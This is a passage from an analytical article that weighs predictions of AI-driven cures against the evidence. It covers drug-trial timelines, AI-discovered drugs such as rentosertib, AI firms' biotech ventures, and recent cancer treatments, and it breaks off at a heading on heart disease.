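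The FDA has also proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to individual patients, which it introduced in November 2025 and followed with draft guidance in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). A conventional trial may be impossible for someone with a unique genetic fault, so the framework could save many years. It would do little for heart disease or most mental illness, because no single fault explains these conditions.

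Other changes are meant to shorten the period before phase 1. HHS estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months if they submitted only the data needed to begin testing safely in people. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. These changes should barely reduce certainty about whether a drug works, because the later trials stay the same. They also can't make a bad drug work, and *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of the AI trials company QuantHealth, as saying that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success".

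### Starting trials in China and Australia

Companies can already start trials sooner by going abroad. In Australia a trial can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan, and China requires applicants to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying, according to HHS. American companies take an average of 380 days to get from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to filing their application, and may then face the delays over contracts and ethics reviews. These figures don't cover quite the same steps, but it seems plausible that going abroad would save several months to a year.

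Starting trials sooner does not guarantee that a drug will reach the market much sooner. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* found that innovative drugs China approved in 2023 had taken an average of 7.2 years to get from their first Chinese trial approval to the market. About half took less than five years, though, so a typical drug there may move considerably faster than the average. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because some drugs may have been tested in trials elsewhere before their first Chinese trial.

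China also gives hospital researchers more flexibility to begin human tests of some advanced treatments, such as cell and gene therapies. HHS says comparable American trials might take years to start, but that the Chinese system involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control. These early trials can quickly show whether an idea is worth pursuing, but a company would usually still need larger trials before it could sell the treatment in the United States or Europe.

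### AI in recruitment and paperwork

AI could also speed up trials without changing the evidence that regulators require. It can search medical records for eligible patients, draft documents and help companies prepare the next trial before the current one ends. AI could save the most time on recruitment. Recruitment took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies.

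If a drug went through three trials and each took 16.3 months to recruit, instant recruitment would save about four years. That would move the latest start in the middle case from November 2028 to late 2032. Four years is an upper limit because phase 1 trials are small and often fill faster, and software can't create eligible patients or make them agree to take part. Writing a trial report in minutes instead of months, which is Anthropic's example, would save less time but would hardly reduce certainty if people checked the report carefully.

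So far, these savings have not shown up in the industry's totals. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that its measure of the whole clinical development process fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, and that the gaps between trials grew by three months. These figures mostly describe trials planned before the latest AI models existed, so they are weak evidence of what those models could do. But a September 2026 review, summarized in Nordqvist's *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026), also offers methods and examples rather than proof of savings across the industry. The review suggests using AI to simulate patients or build comparison groups from existing records, which could shrink trials further. The reliability of these methods depends on their data and assumptions, and they cannot automatically replace a randomized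 comparison.

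## What has AI achieved in drug development so far?

AI has sped up the early stages of drug development and can save a lot of time on paperwork, but there is little evidence so far that the drugs it finds are more likely to help patients. By early November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug designed entirely by AI, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (2026). Rentosertib, a drug developed with generative AI to treat scarred lungs, began phase 3 in September.

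### What AI does at each step

A company first has to choose which protein a drug should target. AI systems rank proteins by combining data on which genes are unusually active in diseased tissue with genetic studies, scientific papers and patents. Better judgement would probably help most at this step, because even a perfectly designed drug will fail if it targets the wrong protein. Progress at this step is also the hardest to measure, because nobody learns whether a target was right until patients have taken the drug, often many years later. Companies can count the targets their software has assessed, but the count is little evidence that they chose well.

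Next, researchers usually want to know the target's shape. Determining it in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's sequence, often within minutes. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions for most proteins were about as accurate as laboratory results, and DeepMind has since published more than 200 million predicted structures. No other step has such a clear measured gain. But knowing the shape is only part of the problem. Chemists have used laboratory structures to design drugs since the 1980s, and most of those drugs failed.

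Chemists then need a molecule that fits the target, reaches the right part of the body and does little harm elsewhere. Miles Congreve, chief scientific officer of Isomorphic Labs, compares the traditional search, with its many laboratory tests, to "Whac-a-Mole" (Fortune, 2026). Generative models propose molecules that should meet several requirements at once, and chemists make only the most promising. Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, says its projects usually produce a candidate in 12 to 18 months and require making 60 to 200 molecules each. Conventional projects often take several years and require thousands of molecules.

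Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gives a more conservative estimate that AI can save up to two of the four years his company spends on early discovery on average (赵, 2026, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*). Narasimhan also sits on Anthropic's board, so he has little reason to play AI down.

Antibodies, the large proteins behind many cancer and immune drugs, were harder to design by computer until recently. Companies can now generate tightly binding antibodies for a large share of the targets they try, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*. They still need antibodies that are stable and practical to manufacture. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira, expects progress on both but doubts that anyone will soon get a finished drug candidate by "pushing a button".

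Once a drug candidate enters human trials, AI can help choose patients, compare trial designs and draft documents for regulators. AI saves a lot of time on the documents, and the savings are easy to measure. It is much less clear whether AI can plan better trials, and the September review that Nordqvist summarized warns that the tools need validation and human oversight first. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski (2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*) that he fears AI will handle statistics and medical writing but not opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients, which is where most of the money goes.

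### Rentosertib

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Doctors do not know what causes it, and many patients die within five years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Cossed Wires*, presents the drug as an example of a nobler side to the AI hype.

Insilico began looking for a target in 2019. Its software searched data from scarred tissue for genes that seemed to drive the disease, and used published papers, patents and trial records to rate how new each potential target was. The company chose TNIK, an enzyme that passes signals inside cells, from a shortlist of about 20 proteins. Researchers had already studied TNIK in cancer and made molecules that block it, so the software's contribution was to identify it as a target for lung scarring.

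A second program then generated molecules to fit the part of TNIK that a drug would need to block. Insilico's chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them before settling on rentosertib. The company went from target to candidate in about 18 months and reached phase 1, which began in February 2022, in less than 30 months. A few volunteers in Australia had taken tiny doses the previous November. Discovery and preclinical testing take 5.5 years by the older industry averages, so Insilico saved about three years.

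In the phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on rentosertib had at least one side effect, compared with 71% on the placebo. The side effects that made patients stop treatment were mostly liver damage and diarrhoea.

Researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. The disease normally gets steadily worse, so an improvement is unusual, but with so few patients the result could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was about 119 millilitres, and combining their published margins of error gives a 95% range from roughly 10 millilitres worse than the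 placebo to 250 better. By the formula for trial size given earlier, a trial would need about 42 patients per group, more than twice as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Insilico gave the drug to its first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, nearly two years after it announced the phase 2 results. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which would mean between September 2029 and September 2030.

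On that schedule, rentosertib will take roughly seven and a half to eight and a half years to go from the start of phase 1 to approval. The median for recently approved drugs is 8.3 years on the standard route and 7.0 with an expedited programme. AI made the discovery of rentosertib much faster, but testing it is taking about as long as usual. If it succeeds, the whole project will have taken 10 or 11 years. The drug is being tested against lung scarring, which is not one of the diseases Amodei named.

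### The wider record

At least 75 drugs or vaccines from companies built around AI had entered human trials by January 2024, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Fortune (2025). Later totals vary widely because there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. Some lists include any company that uses machine learning, while others require AI to have found the target or designed the molecule. Primack and Rychlewski reported in September 2026 that few of these drugs had moved beyond phase 2, although venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade.

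*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of success rates. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 (88%) had passed, compared with about 47% for the industry. In phase 2, 4 of 10 (40%) had passed, compared with 28% for the industry.

The phase 1 difference looks real, though AI may not explain all of it. Some of these drugs acted on targets that other companies had already found to be safe. A small company with only one or two drugs also has a strong reason to continue when a large one would stop. In phase 2, ten drugs are too few to show whether there is a difference. A result of 4 in 10 would not be surprising if the true pass rate were anywhere from 12% to 74%.

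If both rates held up, and AI-discovered drugs did as well as other drugs in phase 3 and regulatory review, about 18% of those entering phase 1 would reach the market, compared with 6.7% for the industry. If only the phase 1 advantage is real, the figure is about 12%. It could be lower, because weak drugs that pass phase 1 may fail in phase 2. Bilodeau (2026) similarly warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the early advantage might not last.

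AI's clinical impact has been "disappointingly limited", according to a Nature Reviews Drug Discovery paper that Primack and Rychlewski summarized. The paper found that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but that they run into the same trouble in phase 2 trials as any others. Much of the problem is that data on cells are often sparse and usually messy. Commenting on the paper, the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe doubted that anyone knows how to clean up such data for AI, or that it can be done at all.

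The table lists some drugs that have tested the idea so far. They are well-known cases, so their results can't be used to estimate a success rate.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or computer modelling did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | In phase 3 since September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped design the molecule | Succeeded in phase 3, December 2025 |
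| Ulotaront | Schizophrenia | Analysed how it changed the behaviour of mice | Failed two phase 3 trials, 2023 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Found the target | Failed phase 2, 2023 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing molecule to the disease | Dropped after phase 2, 2025 |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Found the target | Failed in an early trial |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Dropped after phase 1, 2022 |

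AI has produced a phase 3 success only if zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Its designers relied mainly on simulations of the physics of molecules, with machine learning in a supporting role. Anyone who excludes it for that reason has to wait for rentosertib's phase 3 results.

In January 2020, DSP-1181 became one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials. Its developers, Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon, said the design work had taken less than a year instead of the usual four or more. They dropped it two years later because it had not met their criteria in phase 1. Exscientia later merged with Recursion, which shelved REC-994 and two other drugs in May 2025 in what Fortune (2025) describes as a cost-cutting effort. REC-994 had seemed promising on brain scans after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement.

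AI has helped with one treatment that regulators have approved. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill made by Eli Lilly. Trials found that it reduced deaths among hospitalized patients. The FDA authorized it for emergency use in November 2020 and fully approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. Testing went quickly because Lilly already had the molecule and knew a lot about its safety, which is also why baricitinib is not on most lists of AI-discovered drugs.

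The most relevant case for cancer is a vaccine from Moderna and Merck for people who have had surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. An algorithm compares the DNA of a patient's tumour with that of healthy cells and selects mutations that the immune system might recognize. Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine with up to 34 of them, and the patient takes it with Merck's existing drug Keytruda. By September 2026 the companies had announced that the treatment met its goals in phase 3, making the cancer less likely to return or spread to distant parts of the body. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but note that the algorithm makes decisions about individual patients and did not develop the drug. It is still a good sign for Amodei's prediction, because nobody could choose the mutations quickly enough for each patient without software.

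### Isomorphic Labs and Vertex's test

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, has the best-known technology in the field and some of the largest backers. It has worked with Eli Lilly and Novartis on targets that include mutated proteins that are common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancer and that earlier chemists found very hard to block. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion and two days later signed a research deal with Merck, according to *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026).

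Isomorphic had still not begun a human trial, as Newsroom America noted in its summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article. Demis Hassabis, who founded the company in 2021, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. Five years without a trial is about average by the older industry figures. Isomorphic, which has perhaps the best structural models, has therefore not yet been faster than conventional drug companies at reaching patients, but the delay does not mean that its technology has failed.

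Jeff Leiden of Vertex told *The Wall Street Journal* that Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to work through a dataset of 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. He thought that AI did not work by itself, and that the companies claiming otherwise, most of which Vertex had looked at, could not do what they said.

Chinese outlets had reported Leiden's "complete BS" remark by 5 November 2026, five days before Anthropic released its video, so he cannot have been responding to the roadshow. According to 金融界, he was dismissing Amodei's September statement that it was possible to cure most human diseases within five to ten years, not the 90% claim that Ramesh reported. He would presumably think no better of the November prediction, which is firmer. The *Journal* reported a milder view from AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, who thought it a little premature to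 say that AI would cure cancer.

Vertex's test is not conclusive. Leiden did not say when it took place, and AI from 2020 would be a poor guide to AI in 2026. The dataset may also have contained nothing worth finding. And the test involved searching a fixed collection, whereas Insilico and Isomorphic design new molecules. Still, 50 failures out of 50 are hard to reconcile with AI drug companies' advertising, and Vertex had good reason to want at least one success.

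Leiden (2026), in *Vertex's executive chairman*, puts Vertex's success rate in trials at over 70%, against 10% to 20% for the industry, and argues that making more bets does not necessarily produce more successes. Vertex made its name with drugs for cystic fibrosis, a disease with a known genetic cause. Its experience suggests that understanding a disease raises the odds of success much more than having many candidates does. Amodei would agree that understanding matters, since he expects AI to supply it. But Leiden's figures count against the hope that having many AI-generated candidates will make up for ignorance about depression or Alzheimer's disease.

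### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic began by selling tools to scientists. It launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and Claude Science, a workbench for researchers, in the summer of 2026. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) reported that the company also planned its own studies of overlooked diseases. In September the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk agreed to use Claude Science as part of its aim to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company", according to Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026).

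By then Anthropic had also started buying biotech companies. In April it acquired Coefficient Bio for about $400 million, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. Anthropic was probably paying mainly for people, since Coefficient had only a handful of known employees and had published nothing about its technology. Its founders, Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, had worked on machine learning at Genentech, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*.

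In July it bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder and only full-time employee, Cody Tranbarger, was working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy that affect children. Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, shipping and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. The early results were positive. One person was able to run the project, which suggests that Claude can do a lot of administrative work.

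Liu reports that Anthropic expects to start a human trial of one of these treatments no earlier than the end of 2028. At the usual pace, approval would come at the end of 2036, just after the deadline for Amodei's prediction. A treatment for a rare childhood disease might well move faster. But this is the only one of Anthropic's own drugs with a published date for human testing, and it would not affect any of the four diseases he named.

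Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company also runs a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). The lab partly addresses the complaint that AI can analyse data but not produce any. In November the company announced that researchers working with Claude had built vaults, large hollow particles in human cells, in bacteria and determined their structure. Scientists discovered vaults in 1986 and still do not know what they do. Claude helped cut the time to purify the particles from about three days to 90 minutes.

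The fullest account of Anthropic's progress is its 27 October update, *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). The table gives the main results from five of Anthropic's six partners. The sixth, the investment firm The Column Group, has used Claude to assess 45 pairings of a drug target with a disease.

| Partner | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesign part of a CAR-T therapy for solid tumours | Genetic instructions about 70% shorter, with about 10 times as many receptors on the immune cells |
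| Divergence Labs | Design antibodies for food allergy | About 35,000 designs in a month, including 3 parts that beat the standard drug in early tests |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improve existing drug candidates | 1,010 variants tested in about 10 weeks, with binding more than 10 times stronger in the best |
| Enveda | Check manufacturing documents | Review time cut from more than 25 hours to less than 3 |
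| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analyse plans for early trials | A first analysis from one prompt, instead of several days' work |

Generate's result matters most for the prediction because it concerns cancer. CAR-T therapy can work extremely well against some blood cancers, but it has mostly failed against solid tumours, which make up the great majority of cancers. The redesigned cells killed tumour cells more efficiently in the laboratory and stayed active for longer, according to *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！* (龙玥, 2026). More receptors should help a cell recognize its target, but in a patient the cell must also get into the tumour, survive there and spare healthy tissue, difficulties that are mostly absent in a dish.

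BigHat's work was closer to ordinary drug development. It raised the temperature at which one cancer drug candidate stays stable by 18°C and slowed the clumping of another more than 100-fold. Such improvements make a drug easier to manufacture and store, but no more likely to act on the right protein.

The paperwork figures are the most impressive. Claude read 1,061 pages for Enveda and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus 7 they had missed. In the press, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlighted the time saved. Enveda's manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on documents. If Claude cut that time by 89%, they could do about three times as much work.

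Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document for Enveda that usually takes people about three months. Even if all other work had to wait for the document, saving three months would shorten a ten-year project by only 2.5%. Many successive steps would need similar savings before patients got a drug noticeably sooner.

### The possible gene editor

Claude's best-known biological discovery is the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Claude found it alongside repeated stretches of DNA like those in CRISPR. The discovery is a better sign of scientific ability than faster document review. If the system becomes a gene-editing tool, it will be the kind of advance that Amodei relies on in his 2024 essay.

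Researchers would still have to show that the system can change DNA in human cells at the right place and rarely anywhere else, then find a way to deliver it to the organs that need it. CRISPR's history suggests how long that might take. Scientists turned CRISPR into a programmable tool in 2012, and the first treatment to use it, Vertex's Casgevy for inherited blood disorders, won approval in Britain in November 2023. The same 11 years, counted from September 2026, would end in 2037. Later gene editors may reach patients faster because CRISPR's developers have already solved many of the practical problems, but a new editor also has to do something CRISPR cannot.

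### OpenAI

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. On 20 October 2026 it announced the purchase of Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents track experiments and work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a trial. It plans to combine them with GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, 刘 reported. OpenAI says about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences. Ellis-Taitt reported that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a leading AI company to buy a whole drug company in 2027. Such a purchase would provide the factories and regulatory staff that AI companies lack, but it would not shorten trials.

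### What the gains mean for cures

Kelsey Piper argues that AI does best at tasks whose results people can verify, and sceptics can apply her argument to drug development. A laboratory can measure within days how tightly an antibody binds to its target, but researchers don't learn whether acting on that target helps patients enough until phase 2, the trial stage with the lowest pass rate. An employee of the AI drug company XtalPi told 刘 that predicting and computing molecules is no longer the bottleneck. If so, speeding up that step further will produce few extra cures.

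The industry's costs have not fallen either. Pam Cheng of AstraZeneca credits AI with "measurable efficiencies" in research and operations, according to BioSpace, but Deloitte estimates that the average cost of developing a drug at 20 large companies rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Most of that spending went on projects that started before the latest AI existed, so the increase is only weak evidence against AI's ability to cut costs.

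Narasimhan's forecast falls between the sceptics' and Amodei's. According to 赵, Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average time for developing a drug from 12 years to 8 over the next decade, and hopes the share of candidates that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. That rise would produce 50% more successes from the same number of candidates. To get ten times as many successes, companies would also have to put nearly seven times as many candidates into trials and find the patients and hospitals to test them. Narasimhan believes that people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, and he does not expect AI to cure cancer in five to ten years.

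Amodei's defenders can fairly reply that the trial record reflects old software. Insilico chose rentosertib's target in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Every drug counted in the published success rates had finished a phase of testing by the end of 2023, so its designers had used AI from years earlier. The strongest models of 2026 are only months old and can run long research projects that no earlier system could have managed, so DSP-1181 is a poor guide to what they can do. Amodei himself was speaking of "sufficiently powerful" AI when he said, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that it could, with human help, fit a century of medical progress into ten years.

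The reply is right about the evidence, but the same delay makes Amodei's deadline harder to meet. On the timetable given earlier, a drug designed today by a current model would not finish an average phase 2 trial until late 2033. Fast cancer trials might give some indication by 2029 or 2030 of whether the newest models choose better targets. Until then, the claim that they do rests mainly on how capable they are at other things.

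Forecasting trial results would be a quicker way to find out. Bristol Myers Squibb already uses Claude to estimate whether its early trials will succeed, and plans to expand the work in 2027. If Anthropic published forecasts for a few hundred phase 2 trials before their results came in, anyone could start checking them against the results within a year or two. Reliably identifying the failures would save companies years of wasted testing, and would be the best evidence so far that AI understands disease well enough to do what Amodei expects. If the forecasts were no better than assuming the industry's average 28% success rate for every trial, that would suggest faster drug design is mostly producing failures sooner.

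## How far is medicine from ending cancer and heart disease?

No treatment now in human trials looks likely to end cancer or heart disease by 2036. But at any given age, people in rich countries are much less likely to die of either than they were 40 years ago, and several treatments had impressive trial results in 2026. Curing most advanced cancers would take discoveries that nobody has made yet. Heart attacks are easier to prevent, and cheap drugs already do it well, but many people never take them or start too late.

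### Deaths from cancer

About 18.5 million people developed cancer in 2023 and 10.4 million died of it, according to *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer*, a study in *The Lancet*. These figures exclude the most common skin cancers, which rarely kill. Since 1990, cases have risen by about 105% and deaths by 74% as the world's population has grown and aged, while the age-standardised death rate has fallen by roughly a quarter. Almost two-thirds of the deaths in 2023 were outside high-income countries (HealthDay, 2025). The researchers expect 18.6 million deaths in 2050 without urgent action, according to The ASCO Post's *Cancer Deaths Expected to Rise to Over 18 Million in 2050*. Their forecast extends past trends and does not allow for a speed-up like the one Amodei predicts.

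*Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel, 2026) projects about 2.1 million new cancer cases and 626,000 deaths in the United States this year. The American Cancer Society, which publishes the report, says the death rate fell by 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023. The average decline of 1.3% a year is slower than the 2% Amodei cited in his 2024 essay, although the rate has fallen faster in some recent years. More Americans die of cancer now than in 1991, when about 515,000 did, because the population is larger and older.

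Siegel credits the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, so some deaths are avoided today because people quit in the 1980s and 1990s. Better drugs can't reproduce that part of the decline. The *Lancet* researchers linked about 42% of cancer deaths in 2023 to risks that people or governments could reduce, most importantly tobacco.

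Medicine has made less progress in preventing new cases. Click2Houston (2026) lists breast, prostate, liver, pancreatic and uterine cancer and melanoma among the cancers becoming more common in the United States. Two million Americans develop cancer every year, so the disease is not a relic of the past, even if most of them survive it.

The five-year survival rate for all cancers combined has reached 70% for the first time, FOX 13 reported, up from about half in the mid-1970s. These rates compare patients with similar people who don't have cancer, so they mostly exclude deaths from other causes. But they can overstate medical progress. If screening finds a fatal tumour three years earlier and the patient still dies on the same date, measured survival rises by three years even though the patient lived no longer. The fall in the death rate is better evidence of progress.

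Once cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, five-year survival drops to 35%, and to 10% for lung cancer. Both rates are much higher than they used to be, but they are still low.

### Why cancer is so hard to cure

A cell becomes cancerous when it builds up mutations that keep it dividing and help it avoid dying. Many different combinations of mutations can do this, in almost any tissue. Two women with breast cancer may therefore need different drugs. Herceptin, for example, helps mainly the 15% to 20% of patients whose tumours make too much of a protein called HER2.

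The cells within one tumour also differ, because they keep mutating as they divide. A tumour a centimetre across can contain about a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug could kill all the others and leave 100 survivors, which would grow back into a tumour that no longer responds to it.

Doctors can sometimes get around this by combining drugs. If a second drug works in a completely different way and cells resist it just as rarely, only about one cell in 100 trillion will resist both, and a tumour of a billion cells will probably contain none. Doctors have cured several cancers this way, but a single change often protects a cell against more than one drug, and patients can tolerate only so much toxic treatment at once.

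Cancer is harder to cure once it has spread. A surgeon can remove a single tumour, but not hundreds of tiny deposits in the liver, lungs and bones, each of which may have picked up different mutations. Some cancer cells also lie dormant for years. Breast cancer can come back 20 years after treatment, so even if a drug cured it in 2030, doctors might not know that by 2036.

### Three cancers

Testicular cancer is an example of successful cancer treatment. Before doctors began using the drug cisplatin in the 1970s, about nine in ten men whose disease had spread widely died. Combinations that include cisplatin now cure about 80% of such patients, and five-year survival for everyone with the disease is about 95%. Testicular cancer cells are unusually bad at repairing the damage cisplatin does to their DNA. Most other cancers repair it better, and doctors have cured far fewer of them in 50 years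 of trying similar drugs.

Myeloma, a cancer of antibody-making cells in the bone marrow, has become a chronic disease for many patients. Five-year survival has risen from 32% in the mid-1990s to 62%. Doctors now have several kinds of drug for it and switch to another when one stops working. Most patients still relapse eventually. Siegel said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that research had turned many cancers "from a death sentence into a chronic disease".

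Pancreatic cancer is still mostly fatal, and about 13% of patients survive five years after diagnosis. Early tumours cause few symptoms, so doctors usually find the cancer after it has spread. According to the FDA, about 67,000 Americans develop the disease each year.

### A new drug for pancreatic cancer

On 26 August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a daily tablet from Revolution Medicines, for people whose pancreatic cancer has spread and who have already had treatment or are too ill for combination chemotherapy. The drug blocks RAS, a protein that signals cells to grow. In more than 90% of pancreatic cancers, a mutation keeps RAS switched on.

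Researchers have known since 1982 that mutated RAS drives human cancers, but its smooth surface left drugs almost nowhere to bind. Daraxonrasib first attaches to another protein in the cell, cyclophilin A, and the pair then binds to RAS and stops it sending signals. The oncologist Brian Wolpin explained this mechanism to Wahner (2026), in *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*. Earlier RAS drugs, approved from 2021 for lung cancer, blocked only one mutation, which is rare in pancreatic cancer.

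In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 500 previously treated patients to daraxonrasib or chemotherapy. The results in the table are from Wahner, except for one-year survival, which is from Targeted Oncology's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026).

| | Daraxonrasib | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 13.2 months | 6.7 months |
| Alive after one year | About 53% | 17% to 19% |
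| Median time until the cancer worsened or the patient died | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Tumour shrank substantially | 31.6% | 11.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Stopped treatment because of side effects | 1.2% | 11.2% |

Patients on the new drug died at 40% of the rate of those on chemotherapy. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much smaller benefit, a death rate 70% of that on chemotherapy, according to the US National Cancer Institute's RAS Initiative. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. This can bias judgements about side effects but is unlikely to explain so large a difference in deaths.

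Half the patients had still died after about 13 months. The cancer usually starts growing again because its cells switch RAS signalling back on, and researchers are now combining daraxonrasib with other drugs to prevent this. They are also giving it earlier. CURE's *Rasonque Plus Chemo Shows Lasting Responses in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), which uses the drug's brand name, reported on a study of 61 people who had not had treatment for their advanced cancer. Daraxonrasib plus chemotherapy shrank tumours substantially in 60.7% of them, and about 77% were alive after a year. In five patients the tumours disappeared from scans. The study had no comparison group, but one phase 3 trial is now testing daraxonrasib as a first treatment and another is testing it in people who have had surgery.

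The history of this drug supports part of Amodei's argument. Daraxonrasib took only about four years to go from its first human trial, in mid-2022, to approval, and the FDA finished its review six and a half months early. Researchers had spent the previous four decades working out how to block RAS. If AI could shorten such searches, patients might gain far more than from quicker trials. But the drug added only about six and a half months to median survival, and that was one of the best results ever in pancreatic cancer.

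### Personalised vaccines

The personalised melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck now has full phase 3 results. Researchers enrolled 1,137 people after surgeons had removed all visible melanoma. Everyone received the immune drug Keytruda. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, and the rest received a placebo.

*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that 82.2% of vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence after two years, compared with 70.0% of unvaccinated patients. Doctors would need to vaccinate about eight patients to prevent one recurrence or death within two years. The groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving doses. Severe side effects were barely more common with the vaccine.

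It is too early to know whether the vaccine helps people live longer. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reported that in an earlier, smaller trial, 68.8% of vaccinated patients were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 49.1% of those on Keytruda alone. That suggests the protection lasts, though almost a third of the vaccinated patients had relapsed or died.

Melanoma is also a favourable cancer to start with. Sunlight gives melanoma cells an unusually large number of mutations, so the immune system has plenty of abnormal proteins to recognise, and Keytruda already works well against the disease. Pancreatic tumours usually have far fewer mutations. Steinzor reported that the investment bank BMO Capital Markets warned against assuming the result would carry over to other cancers. Merck and Moderna are running nine phase 2 and 3 trials of the vaccine, including three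 phase 3 trials in lung cancer, where success would matter much more.

### Cell therapies

CAR-T therapy has produced the most striking long-term results in myeloma. *Long-Term (≥5-Year) Remission and Survival After Treatment With Ciltacabtagene Autoleucel* reports on 97 people whose disease had come back or stopped responding after several earlier treatments. Such patients had typically lived about a year. After one infusion of engineered cells called cilta-cel, median survival was 60.7 months, and 32 of the 97 were alive at least five years later with no progression of their disease.

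The researchers called the treatment "potentially curative", according to MyMyelomaTeam, a website for patients. That seems fair for the third of patients who did best, though the trial had no comparison group and myeloma can return late. Cilta-cel can also cause severe, sometimes fatal, side effects. The manufacturer has to make each dose from the patient's own immune cells, and the US list price is around half a million dollars. These are serious obstacles for a treatment that would have to reach patients everywhere.

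Solid tumours have been much harder to treat with CAR-T therapy, but in 2026 China approved satri-cel, the first CAR-T therapy for a solid tumour, for some advanced stomach cancers, according to AABB's *China Approves World’s First CAR T-Cell Therapy for Solid Tumors* (2026).

The approval was based on a randomised phase 2 trial in 156 people who had already tried at least two treatments. With the engineered cells, the median time before the cancer worsened or the patient died was about 3.3 months, compared with 1.8 months on standard drugs. Median survival was 7.9 months instead of 5.5. The trial showed that engineered cells can work against a solid tumour, but most of these very ill patients gained only a little time.

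### Deaths from heart disease

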